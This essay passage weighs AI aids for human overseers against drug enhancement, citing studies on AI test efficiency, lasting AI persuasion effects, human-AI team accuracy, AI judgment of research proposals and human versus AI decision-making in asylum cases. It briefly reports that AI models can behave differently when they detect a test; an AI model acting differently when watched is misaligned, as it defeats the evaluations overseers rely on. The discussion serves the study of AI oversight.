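AI aids are much safer to test than drugs. Erler and Müller think concerns about bodily safety apply mainly to devices that connect a computer to the brain. Paul's company could give a critic 1,000 reports with planted errors in one night and repeat the test after every update, whereas a pharmaceutical company could neither arrange nor get permission for an overnight trial of a new stimulant on 1,000 surgeons.

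Better methods are making these tests shorter. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a statistical technique from educational testing to eight safety tests and 192 language models. For several of the tests, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score. A customer could also use the technique to detect when a provider has replaced the model behind a service without announcing it. Erler and Müller suggest certifying AI advisers, much as we certify human ones, and designing them to justify each recommendation in detail.

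This is an advantage over drugs, and it weakens the safety objection to enhancement and the conservative worry about changes we can't reverse. But AI models can behave differently when they detect a test, as Rivera and colleagues note, while a tablet has the same ingredients in a trial as at home.

Switching off an AI aid doesn't remove the beliefs it has produced. A stimulant leaves the body within days, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's political opinions remained a month after the conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims more than undid the damage. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the participants had heard falsehoods and could rebut each one, whereas an overseer's employer would first have to discover the error.

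### With AI, the alternative may be no human

Participants in the enhancement debate mostly compared an enhanced person with an unenhanced one. They asked whether the enhanced person had cheated the other or become less authentic. But an employer who thinks Paul's judgment is too poor even with an AI's help can also let an AI judge the reports without him.

Replacing the person with a machine was sometimes an option before. An air force deciding whether to give its pilots modafinil could have considered flying more drones. But for most of the tasks in the debate, such as writing an exam or reviewing an argument, no machine could take the person's place. Now a machine often can, and those who value unaided human activity have less reason to oppose aids, because enhancement might damage the dignity of human activity, as Kass worried, but replacing the person would remove the activity altogether.

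Whether Paul should stay depends partly on whether he and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues report that in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to worsen performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and those from the last two of those years showed no overall effect.

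Combining a person's judgment with an AI's can make the answers worse. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and Paul overrules it on ten. If he is right about six of those ten, the total rises to 92, but if he is right about only four, it falls to 88. If a better AI gets 98 right and Paul still overrules ten answers, only 92 will be correct even if he catches both errors. As the AI improves, Paul can help only if he overrules it less often and knows when to do so.

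### Where people still judge better

AI has not overtaken people at every kind of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. From these, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, and the other models' results could be explained by chance.

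The models had identifiable weaknesses. Some changed their preferences when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the researchers had told both the models and the human judges not to focus on this.

This is the most relevant evidence on whether AI can oversee AI research, but it has limits. The answers counted as correct are researchers' opinions, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which were worthwhile. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence, so the human score depends on choosing clear cases. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could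 not search the web.

Other studies of research judgment had similar results. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older model, agreed less with a human panel's ranking of proposals than individual reviewers did (a correlation of 0.42 against 0.57, where 1 means the same order). *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that people in the same fields went on to do. Even groups of agents up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human communities, so an employer can't make up for weak judgment just by running more copies.

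All three use human choices as the standard, which favours humans. AI seems better at designing research than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested both in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses, according to which AI is now better than human experts at directing its own research.

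AI models can't fully handle ordinary office work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These comparisons suggest keeping a person on tasks whose results nobody can quickly check, but they don't show how much an AI aid would help that person.

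### Should a human judge stay?

One reason to keep a human involved is that people and AI models make different mistakes. A weaker judge can add more than a stronger one that misses the same errors as the agent. In the example of the three critics, the one that shared all the agent's blind spots found none of the remaining 20 errors. Paul catches only 40% of errors on his own, but if that rate holds for these 20, he would find eight.

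This benefit disappears if Paul reads the AI's verdict first and adopts it, as many of Jones and colleagues' participants did. A second opinion from an unrelated AI model might also be cheaper than Paul's. And Recchia and colleagues point out that the advantage people get from knowing things that models don't is shrinking as the models improve. Accuracy is a sound reason to keep Paul for some kinds of work today, but it may not be next year.

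The argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on who is more accurate. A person seeking asylum may want the decision to come from someone whom the public has authorised to make it and can remove from office. No electorate has given that authority to the company that trains an AI judge. Someone must also decide whether an AI judge is good enough to replace people. If another AI decides, someone has to establish that it can be trusted, which raises the same question again.

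The main objection is that errors harm people. If officials wrongly refuse ten applicants in a hundred and an AI would wrongly refuse five, keeping the officials leaves five more people without protection. Those five could reasonably say they would have preferred a correct decision to a human one. A critic can add that an official who approves whatever the AI recommends has only the appearance of authority. And people could still keep control by setting the rules, auditing a sample of decisions and hearing appeals.

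These objections are strong when someone can establish how often the AI and the officials are wrong. When nobody can, for example because a decision depends on how much risk to an applicant is acceptable, the claim that the AI is more accurate has little meaning, and the public has good reason to want publicly accountable people to decide. An asylum office could apply both arguments by letting an AI grant the clearest applications and sending every proposed refusal to an official, who would read the file before seeing the AI's reasons.
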